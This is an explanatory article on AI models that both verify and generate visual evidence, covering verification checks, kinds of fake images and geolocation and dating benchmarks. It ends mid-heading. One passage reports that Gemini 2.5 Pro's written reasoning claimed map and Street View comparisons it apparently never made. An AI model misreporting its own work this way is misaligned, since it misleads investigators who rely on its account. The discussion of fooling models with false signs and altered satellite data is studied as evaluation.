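# AI Systems as Makers and Debunkers of Fabricated Visual Evidence

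## What it means to verify or fabricate visual evidence

Visual verification means checking whether a photograph, video or satellite image shows what somebody says it shows. Journalists, human rights investigators and fact-checkers do it every day, mostly with material that strangers have posted online. They are trying to catch fabricated evidence, which is material that somebody has made, altered or relabelled so that it seems to prove something that did not happen. Some AI models can now suggest where and when a picture was taken, and others can produce a convincing picture of an event that never took place.

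A case from early 2026 illustrates the kind of question an investigator has to settle. On 28 February, U.S. strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a port city in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of long rows of small new graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Later verification work confirmed that the photograph was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*).

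Nobody who saw the post on the first day could have verified the photograph just by looking at it. The person who posted it may not have taken it, so a verifier would look for an earlier or fuller copy and try to identify the photographer. They would also need to establish whether the cemetery is in Minab, whether the photographer took the picture after the strike, and whether the graves are those of the children from the school. Even a genuine, recent photograph of a cemetery in Minab would not settle that last question without evidence from outside the frame that ties the graves to the strike.

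### The order of the checks

These are close to the questions on a one-page photo checklist from First Draft (2017), an organisation that trained journalists to verify online material. First Draft's longer guide, *Verifying Online Information*, last updated in October 2019, puts whether the event happened ahead of all these questions. If a video shows angry queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport, it makes sense to look for reports of trouble there before researching the uploader.

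The next check is provenance, the record of who made a picture, when, where, and how it has circulated since. First Draft treats this as the most important check because errors here spread to all the others. A reposted picture carries the reposter's name and the date of the repost, so an investigator who mistakes the copy for the original will check the wrong person and the wrong date. The main tool is reverse image search, which takes a picture as the query and returns matching pictures from the web. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) advises investigators to assume from the start that the material is inaccurate or copied from elsewhere.

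Even a successful search may not find the original. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for investigations that may end in court. It recommends the phrase "first copy found online" over "first copy online", because the original may have disappeared or passed through emails and private chat groups before anyone posted it publicly.

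Establishing who made a picture means identifying the photographer, who is often not the account holder. In First Draft's example, an eyewitness in Cairo sends a video to a friend in Paris, who posts it. The friend's account history provides little information about the scene in Cairo, but the eyewitness can answer questions and supply the original file. Digital cameras record the time, the camera settings and sometimes the coordinates in that file as Exif data, which almost all social media platforms remove on upload.

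Investigators can test a caption's claims about place and time against the physical world, so they do not have to trust the uploader. Geolocation means working out from a picture's contents where the photographer stood, usually by matching buildings, roads, hills and signs to maps and satellite images. Chronolocation means working out when the picture was taken, using shadows, weather and other clues. Neither can rely on the time and place the platform displays, because the timestamp records when the picture was uploaded and anyone can set a false location tag.

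First Draft's last check is motivation, although the 2019 guide acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to verify why someone took or shared a picture. It still helps to know whether the photographer was a passer-by or a party to the dispute. The Berkeley Protocol covers this in its source analysis. It also includes technical analysis of the file and its metadata, and content analysis, which includes checking whether the material contradicts itself and whether other evidence corroborates it. An Amnesty International checklist that Advocacy Assembly reproduces also covers what conclusions the material can support.

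On 17 October 2023 an explosion struck the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City, and bystanders filmed the flames. The videos were real, but they could not show who was responsible. Investigators still tried to determine this from the footage. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes*, investigations by major newsrooms and independent groups contradicted one another in some cases, and corrections and editors' notes followed.

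Only the early place of provenance is really fixed. First Draft's own two guides put place and date in opposite orders, and progress on one check often helps with another. What matters more is how strong each answer is. The 2017 checklist grades every answer on a five-step scale from red to green, and the ends of each scale look like this:

| Check | Weakest answer (red) | Strongest answer (green) |
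|---|---|---|
| Is it the original? | Identical pictures were online before the event | The source sent it directly and has spoken to the investigator |
| Who took it? | It came from an anonymous email or chat number | The source answered questions, and the answers fit the Exif data, the weather and the source's online history |
| Where? | No location data and no visual clues | The source named other landmarks nearby, and they match online maps |
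| When? | An anonymous sender and no Exif data | Exif data and other checks agree on the time |
| Why? | Nobody knows who the photographer is | The photographer has explained the circumstances |

In an interview with Poynter (2015), a journalism institute, First Draft said that publication requires green on all five checks, but acknowledged that complete verification is very difficult because some hoaxers are highly skilled.

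Nearly every green answer requires a conversation with the photographer. This is a problem for open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using only publicly available material such as social media posts, maps and satellite images. (Journalists tend to use OSINT for the whole practice, while the Berkeley Protocol reserves "intelligence" for material that supports decisions, often military or political ones.) The Protocol defines open-source information as what any member of the public can observe, buy or request, and it counts information from direct exchanges with other internet users as closed source. An OSINT investigator working only from the minister's post would therefore get no further than the middle of most of these scales, and an AI model given only the picture has even less to go on.

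### Four kinds of false evidence

The easiest fake to make is a recycled image, a real picture presented as showing a different event, place or date. After an earthquake in Indonesia on 15 August 2026, a video of young people in a shaking room circulated with captions suggesting that it showed that quake. Full Fact reported in *Old videos of 2025 Philippines earthquake shared* (2026) that the video came from a 2025 earthquake in the Philippines. Checking provenance exposes recycling, since a copy older than the event proves that the image shows something else. Where no older copy turns up, geolocation can expose the false claim. DW, the German broadcaster, examined a satellite image that supposedly showed Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science after an Iranian missile strike, and found that it showed damage from an Israeli attack.

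A caption may give the right place and date for a picture but falsely describe what it shows. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checked a clip that supposedly showed a human body being dragged behind a vehicle. Full Fact's *Viral video shows dead goat being dragged behind vehicle, not human body* (2026) reports that a longer version of the footage included a close-up of a dead goat. Forensic analysis of the file would have been useless because the file was genuine. The content check exposed the lie only because somebody had found the longer version. Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators should capture files whole, with their surrounding context, for much the same reason.

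Altered pictures start from a real scene. In March 2026 news outlets published a sharp photograph of a U.S. pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man moments after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand. Dawn's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (2026) reported that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a watermark in the file, a hidden signal that lets software recognise output from Google's AI. Yet a video showed the same scene, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP then found an earlier copy on Telegram that was identical except that it was blurry, according to The Express Tribune's version of the story (2026). Technical analysis had raised the alarm, but AFP needed the picture's provenance to explain it. Somebody had apparently used AI to "enhance" a real photograph, and the software had invented the missing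 detail.

A wholly generated picture shows no real scene and came from no camera, so investigators have no original to find and must rely on the file and on details that could not exist. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, examined a supposed 1903 photograph of a Bengali woman carrying a British merchant on her back. OpenAI's verification tool found a watermark indicating that the picture came from OpenAI's software. In pictures from the agency SalamPix, DW found a car and a bus that match no existing models. It also found a gunman whose feet differ in size and shape, in a scene captioned as security forces opening fire on protesters in Tehran. Such errors are becoming less useful for detection because developers keep removing them.

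The four categories overlap. A watermark cannot distinguish the pilot case from the merchant case, because it shows only that an AI tool produced the file. DW has also described what was probably a real satellite image with AI-generated fire added. Any of the four can serve as misdirection, which is fabricated evidence meant to lead investigators to the wrong place, time, culprit or conclusion.

### Why exposing a fake is easier than confirming a real picture

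A caption usually makes several claims at once, about the place, the date, the event and whether the file is unaltered. All of them have to be true for the picture to prove what its poster says it proves, so one false claim is enough to discredit it. Finding one earlier copy was enough to debunk the older earthquake video. Confirming a picture requires support for every claim. If an investigator is 90% sure of each of five claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real checks overlap, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why several fairly confident answers can still leave the whole caption in doubt. Agreement between separate kinds of evidence raises the odds, because a faker would have to get the shadows, the street and the witness accounts right together.

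A dispute over a photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell shows how laborious verification can be. McConnell had been out of public view for weeks after a hospitalisation when, on 12 July 2026, his office released a photograph of him and his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Social media users said that it dated from 2023 or that AI had made it. *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, found no earlier copy online. The forensics expert Hany Farid and his team studied the faces, lighting and shading and found no evidence of AI generation, and another expert's analysis agreed. PolitiFact also tried image-checking tools from OpenAI and Google, and neither detected a signal. Each check only failed to find signs of a problem. The search would miss an older copy that was not indexed, and the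 companies' tools look only for traces of their own products, so the case for the photograph depends on the agreement of all the checks.

The asymmetry holds only if the contradiction is real, so a claim that an image is fake also needs to be verified. People often see contradictions where there are none. Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when strangers on the social network Bluesky decided that he was AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Alimardani and Rigot point out that misspelled decorative English is common on mass-produced textiles. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that commercial AI detectors also labeled some authentic war photographs as fake.

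A contradiction in an image can disprove a claim about how the image was made without disproving the event it shows. The four-fingered hands and the watermark showed that the pilot photograph was not an untouched camera image, but it was still true that a pilot had come down in Kuwait.

### Models that read pictures and models that make them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. One part of it converts the picture into lists of numbers that capture shapes, textures, lettering and their arrangement. A language model, trained on large amounts of text and captioned pictures, then combines those numbers with the user's question and writes a reply a fragment of a word at a time. Given a street scene, it might cite the road markings and roof tiles and suggest a town. The reply is a prediction of what text fits the picture. Unless the product also gives the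 model a search engine or a map, it cannot look the town up, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

Full Fact's *From London to Java* shows both the usefulness and the difficulty of using AI to verify video. While tracing a viral video, the fact-checkers got coordinates from ChatGPT that led them to a Google Street View match outside a school dormitory in Indonesia. The location did match a different clip in a compilation, but not the video they were trying to check. The lead was still useful, and they double-checked everything ChatGPT told them.

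An image generator takes a written request, often with a picture to edit, and produces a picture. Many generators start with random visual noise and refine it in stages until it fits the request. Others build the image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The details come from patterns in the training pictures and need not match any real moment, so a generator can invent details such as fingers. Somebody can test a vision-language model's answer against a map, but a generator can do exactly what the user asked and still depict something that never happened.

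A single commercial product now often both interprets and generates images. ChatGPT suggested coordinates to Full Fact, and it also makes pictures, which is why OpenAI offers a tool for recognising them. Google's Gemini also does both. Developers combine these abilities mostly for practical reasons. A customer who uploads a photograph and asks for a change needs software that can interpret the photograph and then redraw it, and both abilities are trained on similar material, pictures with descriptions. Some developers train a single model for both jobs, but others connect separate models behind one chat window, so finding both abilities in one product does not prove that one contributes to the other.

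These products are now available, but researchers may not have measured them properly for this work. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had covered the collection and analysis of open-source material well but neglected verification. The reviewers would leave verification to human analysts for now.

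The first question is therefore how well models perform each of the checks used to verify a picture. The second is whether skill at verification makes a model, or the person using it, better at fabrication. For example, knowing how shadows should fall in Minab in early March could help someone catch a fabricated picture or make a more convincing one. If skill at verification does improve fabrication, then it is a dual-use capability, meaning one that can be used to protect or to harm, and developers and governments have to decide how much harm to accept for the sake of the protection.

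## Finding where a picture was taken

Other checks often depend on geolocation, since looking up the weather or the angle of the sun requires knowing where the picture was taken. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reported that AI models that got the location wrong often got the date and the photographer wrong too.

### From clues to a camera position

To find where a picture was taken, an investigator begins by listing the clues in it. A photograph from Bellingcat, a group that specialises in open-source investigation, shows a hotel on a shoreline and a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. The dunes, the style of the building and any lettering narrow down the region, and the wheel is rare enough to suggest particular towns.

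The clues lead to a short list of candidate places. The photograph of a Ferris wheel on a Dutch beach shows Noordwijk, though a sensible guess would be Scheveningen, a larger, well-known resort further down the coast, beside The Hague.

To choose between the candidates, the investigator compares fixed features, such as roof lines, junctions, sea walls and hills, with maps, satellite images and street-level pictures. The largest street-level collection is Google Street View, which consists of panoramas recorded by Google's camera cars along roads in many countries. A Ferris wheel is less reliable than other features because its owner can take it down, so the reference images should date from around the time of the photograph. Differences count for more than resemblances. The investigator can rule out Scheveningen because its wheel stands on a pier, unlike the one in the photograph.

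The last step is to confirm the camera position. If a corner of the hotel lines up with the hub of the wheel, the photographer stood somewhere on the line through both on the map. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. Everything else in the frame should then appear in the right order from left to right. It is worth being this strict because a match can be wrong, as when Full Fact's dormitory match turned out to belong to a different clip.

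In practice, these steps repeat. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes experts who inspect the informative parts of a picture, make a tentative guess about where it was taken, look for outside evidence, and revise the guess according to how reliable that evidence is.

A vision-language model working alone can do only the first two steps, reading clues and proposing places, but it can do them very well. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests of AI models, told Columbia Journalism Review that models sometimes pick out vegetation, building styles or lettering that he might not recognise at once. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that general-purpose models were among the best geolocation systems available, even though nobody had trained them for the task.

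A model's written reasoning can give the impression that it has consulted a map. In an example from *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a street in Copenhagen's Nørrebro district, and its written steps included comparing the scene with maps and Street View. The paper describes no map tools in the set-up, so the model probably wrote that it had made the comparison without making it. An investigator who receives such an answer still has to check it against a map.

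### How testers score a guess

The choice of measure does a lot to decide how good a model looks. Country accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model names the right country, is the most forgiving. For finer answers, testers ask for coordinates and calculate the great-circle distance, which is the shortest route over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location. They usually use the haversine formula:

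h = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

d = 2R · arcsin(√h)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and R is the Earth's mean radius, about 6,371 km. Testers then report the share of guesses within a set distance, such as 1 km or 25 km, or the median error, meaning that half of the guesses were closer. The median doesn't show how far off the worst guesses were. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o1 on Street View images and found a median error of 183 km but a mean of 681 km, because some guesses were in the wrong part of the world.

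Many tests borrow the score from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players look at a Street View scene and drop a pin on a world map. The company does not publish its rule, but players and researchers have worked out a close approximation, with d in kilometres:

score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492.7)

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same constant, 1,491.7, derived from the size of the game's world map. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score halves only once for about every 1,035 km of error.

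The two Dutch resorts show how lenient this scoring is. Noordwijk beach lies at about 52.24° N, 4.43° E and Scheveningen's pier at about 52.12° N, 4.28° E, roughly 17 km apart by the haversine formula. Since e^(−17/1492.7) is about 0.989, a model that answers "Scheveningen" for a photograph of Noordwijk earns about 4,940 points out of 5,000. The answer also counts as correct for the country and for the 25 km threshold, and fails only at 1 km. If the photograph's caption had correctly said Noordwijk, an investigator who trusted the model would have called it false.

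Average scores can also mislead, because two models with the same average can make very different errors. A model that places nine pictures out of ten perfectly and puts the tenth on the far side of the globe averages about 4,500 points. So does a model that misses every picture by 157 km. The first would be far more useful for verification, provided that somebody catches the error.

### How accurate the models are

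Bellingcat's early results are now mainly of historical interest. In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photos, using Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, as the control. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, and the rest did worse. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first.

Two months later Bellingcat repeated the exercise with 24 models and 20 of the photos, dropping five because they had appeared in its earlier article. It graded each answer from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a correct and specific identification such as a neighbourhood or a trail. AI Mode, a Google search product built on Gemini 2.5, ranked first, according to *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, GIJN's republished version of Bellingcat's report. It was the only tool that identified Noordwijk. Most of the older models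 had at least named the Netherlands, and many chose Scheveningen because of its Ferris wheel.

Surprisingly, GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. Two of its versions placed the Noordwijk photograph in France. In a photo of a city street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high had identified the street, while GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. OpenAI had meanwhile removed o4-mini-high from the menu, so investigators could not go back to it. Twenty photos are too few to rank the models precisely, but the drop was large enough to show that investigators should not assume a newer model is better at locating photos.

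Di Gisi and colleagues also collected 100 private photographs that they or people they knew had taken and never put online, so the pictures could not have been in any model's training data. They tested nine models: five versions of Google's Gemini, two of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's small Gemma 3. They used four prompts. In the simplest, they asked only for the place. In the others, they told the model to write out its reasoning from the visible clues before answering, to think step by step but print only the place, or to alternate between observations and inferences.

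With the plainest prompt, Gemini 3 Pro named the exact place for 66% of the photographs, came within 50 km for 78% and named the right country for 93%. Making it write out its reasoning lowered the exact-place score to 63% with step-by-step reasoning and 61% with alternating observations and inferences. The prompt that asked for thought but no written steps left Gemini 3 Pro at 66% and raised the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51% to 63%. Di Gisi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to writing out the steps rather than to the reasoning itself.

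The 66% figure warrants caution. The researchers accepted either a precise spot or a city as an "exact" place, so the figure does not mean that the model found the street. Nearly all the percentages in their tables also correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 41, which suggests that they may have scored fewer than 100 photographs. If they scored only 41, each photograph is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the differences between prompts for Gemini 3 Pro amount to one or two photographs. The photographs came from 13 European countries and Mexico, and the test included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

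Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified a picture of Marzamemi, a fishing village in Sicily, as Tyre in Lebanon under one prompt and as a beach resort in Crete under another. Palm trees, boats and warm light fit all three places. Asking the same question in two ways is an easy precaution, because conflicting answers show that the clues are not enough to identify the place.

Some of the strongest recent results come from a company's test of its own models. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published in September, includes a test on 6,000 photographs from YFCC100M, a public collection of images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The models saw one still picture at a time, with no tools, metadata or image search. Anthropic had no human results for the same pictures, so it used published figures from competitive GeoGuessr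 players for comparison:

| Model or player group | Median error | Share within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (a Chinese model that anyone can download) | 385 km | 16.7% |
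| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | not given |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photos. The comparison with human players is rough, because the players saw Street View scenes they could turn and move through, while the models saw single frames of much more varied subjects. Anthropic had also removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The right-hand column matters more to an investigator than the median. Even the best model missed by more than 1 km on over three-quarters of the photographs, so its answer usually only narrows down the area to search. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 came within 1 km much more often.

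In a test published in November 2026, Mao and colleagues found that human experts were still ahead of AI models. The 23 models they tested could turn, zoom and move along the road in an offline copy of Street View, taking up to 40 steps before answering. On 42 rounds from the finals of GeoGuessr's world championship, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, the score for missing by about 207 km every time. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. Taking the better of two players raises the human score, and the humans also had a map to click on, but they had only one minute per round.

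The two results are compatible. Mao and colleagues did not test the Mythos models, and their average counts every failure to answer as zero, whereas a minority of bad failures barely affects a median. Across all 23 models, 45.7% of the championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. GPT-5.2 averaged only 524 points on the championship rounds, but 4,324 on the attempts it answered in a second set of 80 locations. The game rewards any guess over none, but an investigator may be better off with a model that reports that it can't identify the place than with one that confidently names the wrong town.

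How failed answers are counted also explains why public leaderboards show higher scores. *GeoGuessBench*, a leaderboard from early 2026, gave 15 models four Street View images of each location and left failed answers out of the averages. GPT-5.2 scored 4,036 there. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 4,771 points and named the right country 95% of the time. (The site gives the number of locations as 100 in one place and 73 in another.) Each model also stated how confident it was, but the same stated confidence means different things from different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence averaged 100%, and it named the right country for 90% of locations. Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 69%, and it named the right country for 84%.

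Models identify the country much more reliably than the street. When Mao and colleagues asked for place names instead of coordinates, the five strongest models named the correct country in 82% to 89% of cases and the correct street in 27% to 45%, though only 11 questions were about streets. None of these tests covers the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Google, so an investigator using one of those needs to test it first on pictures with known locations.

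### What search and maps add

Tools should help a model match features and confirm the camera position, which it cannot do alone, but the gains so far are uneven. When Jay and colleagues let models request more Street View images from the spot where the test picture was taken, mean error over five guesses fell by 28% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an investigator with a single photograph cannot request other views. The nearest equivalent is a video in which the camera turns, or a second picture of the same scene.

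Seeing more views helps the strongest models less. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,646 points on the championship rounds when Mao and colleagues prevented it from moving, more than it scored when it could move. Four weaker models evidently had more trouble managing a search than reading clues. When Mao and colleagues sorted these models' failures by cause, poor navigation and planning contributed to about 80% of the failed attempts to give coordinates, and misreading the scene to only about 15%.

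Web search can make a model's guess worse. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top ten Google Lens results for a picture, its mean error rose from 793 km to 1,470 km. They suspect that irrelevant results misled it. Newer models can have similar trouble. In tests by Mao and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash spent its steps on searching and scored zero on all 42 rounds. But web search nearly doubled the championship score of Kimi K2.5, which had often declined to answer without it.

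Web search seems to help models locate a picture more when the picture contains more to search for. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on EarthWhere, a benchmark they built from 810 images. In the first part, the models chose between four countries, usually neighbours, for each of 500 panoramas. The researchers had filtered out easy scenes with flags or distinctive lettering. Web search did not reliably help on these panoramas, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.2% with it. In the second part, the models had to give precise locations, mostly down to a street or town, for 310 images from videos in which people explain how they located a picture. These images held richer clues, and web access improved results by a relative 6.5% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall accuracy, at 56.3%.

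Li and colleagues trace search failures to particular decisions by the model. It may crop the wrong part of the picture, submit that to an image search and follow the results to the wrong place. Or it may retrieve the right candidate but fail to tell it apart from similar-looking ones. Their system, REVERSE, trains a small model to choose where to look, what to query and which results to trust. After each search, the model must mark which results are useful evidence. The training reward for this step ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero if the model marks everything as useful, so the model cannot earn points by accepting every result.

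After this training, REVERSE placed 48.3% of the photographs in Im2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 Flickr images, within 25 km of their true location and 22.5% within 1 km. A model twice its size without that training managed 37.2% and 10.5%. *GeoVista* (2025) describes a similar system from Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent, with one tool for zooming in on details and another for searching the web. It came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 on most measures on GeoBench, a set of photographs, panoramas and satellite images that the system's developers assembled. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page covers an unrelated benchmark of the same name, built from five GeoGuessr maps, including separate ones for cities and countryside.

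Giving a model access to a map comes closest to the investigator's matching step. *Thinking with Map* (2026) presents a model that consults a map while it reasons, and *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) reports that model's results on a test set called PAVED. A single run placed 3.7% of pictures within 500 m of the correct location and 40.5% within 25 km. Combining four runs with a verifier raised those figures to 9.1% and 51.0%, though some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Even then, more than nine in ten answers were over 500 m off, which is too far to confirm where a camera stood.

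### What makes a picture hard to place

Scenes without distinctive features are the most obvious problem. REVERSE placed 48.3% of pictures within 25 km on Im2GPS3k but only 27.5% on YFCC4k, which has more everyday scenes and fewer landmarks. Its image searches for such scenes tended to return generic results, and an earlier method that compares pictures with a database placed 35.9% of the YFCC4k pictures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found that success depends on landmarks and on urban, outdoor, street-level scenes.

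*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. People tend to photograph things that stand out, which makes their pictures easier to locate. This is a privacy risk but helps verification. It is less clear how far these results apply to images of war and disaster, because the main test sets consist of holiday photos, Flickr pictures and Street View scenes, while an investigator may have a shaky clip of smoke behind a damaged wall.

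Models also do worse in places that fewer people have photographed. Li and colleagues found higher accuracy in North America and Western Europe than elsewhere. In EarthWhere, models scored up to 42.7% higher on images from YouTube, which mostly showed Europe and the Americas, than on images from the Chinese video site Bilibili, which mostly showed China. That gap is probably not a pure measure of regional bias, since the two sites' videos may also differ in difficulty.

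Places with little photographic coverage are harder to identify, because the model has seen fewer pictures of the region and the investigator has fewer reference images to match against. Jay and colleagues note that Street View imagery is scarce in Russia, China and much of Africa, and in rural areas generally. Tests built from Street View therefore contain few pictures from the places where models are likely to be weakest. The 66% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved on mostly European photographs is weak evidence of how well it would locate a cemetery in southern Iran.

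Models also tend to choose the more famous of two similar places. The Ferris wheel led them to Scheveningen. One photograph in Anthropic's test showed the Stags Head, a pub in Cape Town. Mythos 5 placed it correctly, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both mistook it for a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 answered Melbourne, which is in Australia. When a model's answer is a well-known place, it makes sense to check which lesser-known places share the same clue.

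Text in a picture usually helps models work out where it was taken, so misleading text is especially damaging. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 5,111 scenes, each in five versions with different text. All 20 models did worse when the genuine text was missing. When the text pointed to a different part of the world, the median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. For false place names that the researchers could locate on a map, between 6.5% and 20.1% of each model's answers fell within 50 km of the false place. The models had done best on scenes whose original signs named a specific place, and their performance dropped most on those scenes.

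A more capable model was sometimes easier to fool. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL beat a smaller one on the original pictures but did worse when the signs were false. Warnings did not reliably help. When the researchers told two models to watch for conflicts between text and scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed 49% of the conflicts, up from 14%, but GPT-4o mini noticed 19%, down from 33%. Neither model improved at both spotting conflicts and locating the pictures. An investigator can crop the lettering out of a picture and ask again. If the answer changes to another continent, the first answer depended on the sign, and the investigator needs to check the buildings and road markings separately.

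False metadata may be easier for a model to reject than a false clue in the picture, because the model can compare the metadata with everything in the scene. The evidence here is one anecdote about one model. Willison (2025) describes an experiment in which a GeoGuessr player gave OpenAI's o3 images with false GPS coordinates in the Exif data. When he prompted it to read the data, o3 flagged that the coordinates were in suburban Bangkok while the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes.

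A model can also look more skilled than it is if it saw the test images in training. Im2GPS3k, YFCC4k and YFCC100M all consist of pictures that have been on the web for years. Anthropic therefore ran a further test on images from after its models' training data ended, and found a similar spread of results. Mao and colleagues compared the championship rounds, which had been publicly broadcast, with 80 locations they had chosen themselves. Nineteen of the 23 models did better on the new locations, the opposite of what would be expected if they had memorised the broadcasts. Neither check rules out that a model has seen other pictures of the same street, but in ordinary use that counts as knowledge of the place.

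Memorization by the model is more dangerous when the picture is recycled. If the picture has circulated for years with a false caption, the model may have learned the caption too and may repeat it as though it had worked out the location. Running a reverse image search before asking the model reduces that risk. The best test of the model itself is a few of the investigator's own unpublished photographs from the region, since their true locations are certain and no model can have learned them.

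## Working out when a picture was taken

The evidence needed to check a caption's date depends on how the date is wrong. An earlier copy online can prove that a picture is older than the event it is said to show. Datable objects in the scene, such as a new bridge or a shop that has since closed, can help establish the earliest and latest dates the picture could have been taken. Light and vegetation can suggest the time of day and the season, but not the year.

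### Looking for the earliest copy

A picture can't be newer than its first appearance online, so a reverse image search is the quickest way to set a latest possible date. Investigators should still check that the picture was on the page from the start, because a site's owner can add a new picture to an old page.

Reverse image search often finds nothing. In *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026), it returned no web pages for 172 (28%) of 624 news images taken from fact-checking articles. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that a picture is new. *EviScene* (2026) describes an AI agent for checking images that must treat every match as an unverified candidate and may conclude from an empty search only that this particular query found no matching trace.

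News archives can help when image search fails. Tonglet and colleagues built a system that compares a picture with 88,859 articles from the New York Times and the Guardian and retrieves those that seem to concern the same place or event. They gave the three best matches to Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, as evidence. On the 172 images without search results, this combination scored over 8 points higher (out of 100) on a joint measure of date and place than an earlier method that relies on reverse image search.

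Dates remained much harder to identify than places. On a separate set of New York Times photographs, Qwen2.5-VL with the retrieved articles gave the exact date for 4.8% and the exact place for 35.5%. In a manual check of 50 photographs, the researchers found 36 wrong dates and 15 wrong places. Using the articles corrected the model's answer about the place in five cases but made a correct answer wrong in six.

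### Dating changes in the scene

If a picture shows a building that workers finished in May, it dates from May or later. If it shows a standing tree that a storm brought down in August, it dates from before the storm. Investigators look for anything with a start or end they can date, such as scaffolding, road markings, shop signs, election posters and car models. They find the dates using news reports, older Street View panoramas and satellite images.

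The precision of a date depends on how often somebody photographed the place. If a new roundabout is missing from a satellite image from 20 May but visible in one from 3 June, the investigator knows only that it appeared within those two weeks. Some clues limit the date in only one direction. A 2024 election poster rules out 2022 but not 2026, because it may hang on a wall for years. The Noordwijk Ferris wheel would be a good clue to the date if there were a record of when it stood there.

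Satellite archives are the only part of this work with results for late-2026 models. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI agents raw satellite data for 56 sites from 1984 to 2026, a programming environment and an image viewer. The agents had to remove clouds, combine data from different satellites and answer 238 questions about changes on the ground. The researchers gave credit only when an agent was right in all three attempts.

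Twenty-six of the questions asked for a date, the second-hardest of the ten task types by median score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol did best, each answering 17 of the 26 correctly (65.4%). Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest score across all tasks at 85.4%, scored 53.8%. The six leading models had less trouble with calculation than with mapping changes. They scored 92.0% on questions they could answer by calculating directly from the data, but 61.1% on those that required them to map a change from the images.

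Zhang and colleagues also altered the data from one satellite while leaving the others alone, to suggest a change that had not happened on the ground. This turned 53.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. GPT-6 Sol, for example, answered that a stable forest in Argentina had become less green. The output of one run included the fact that a second satellite showed no significant decline, but the answer was still wrong. Before using a change to date a picture, an investigator should find it in images from at least two satellites. These archives suit large changes such as burned forest or new suburbs, and most of the images are too coarse to show a shop sign or a single grave.

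### What a shadow can prove

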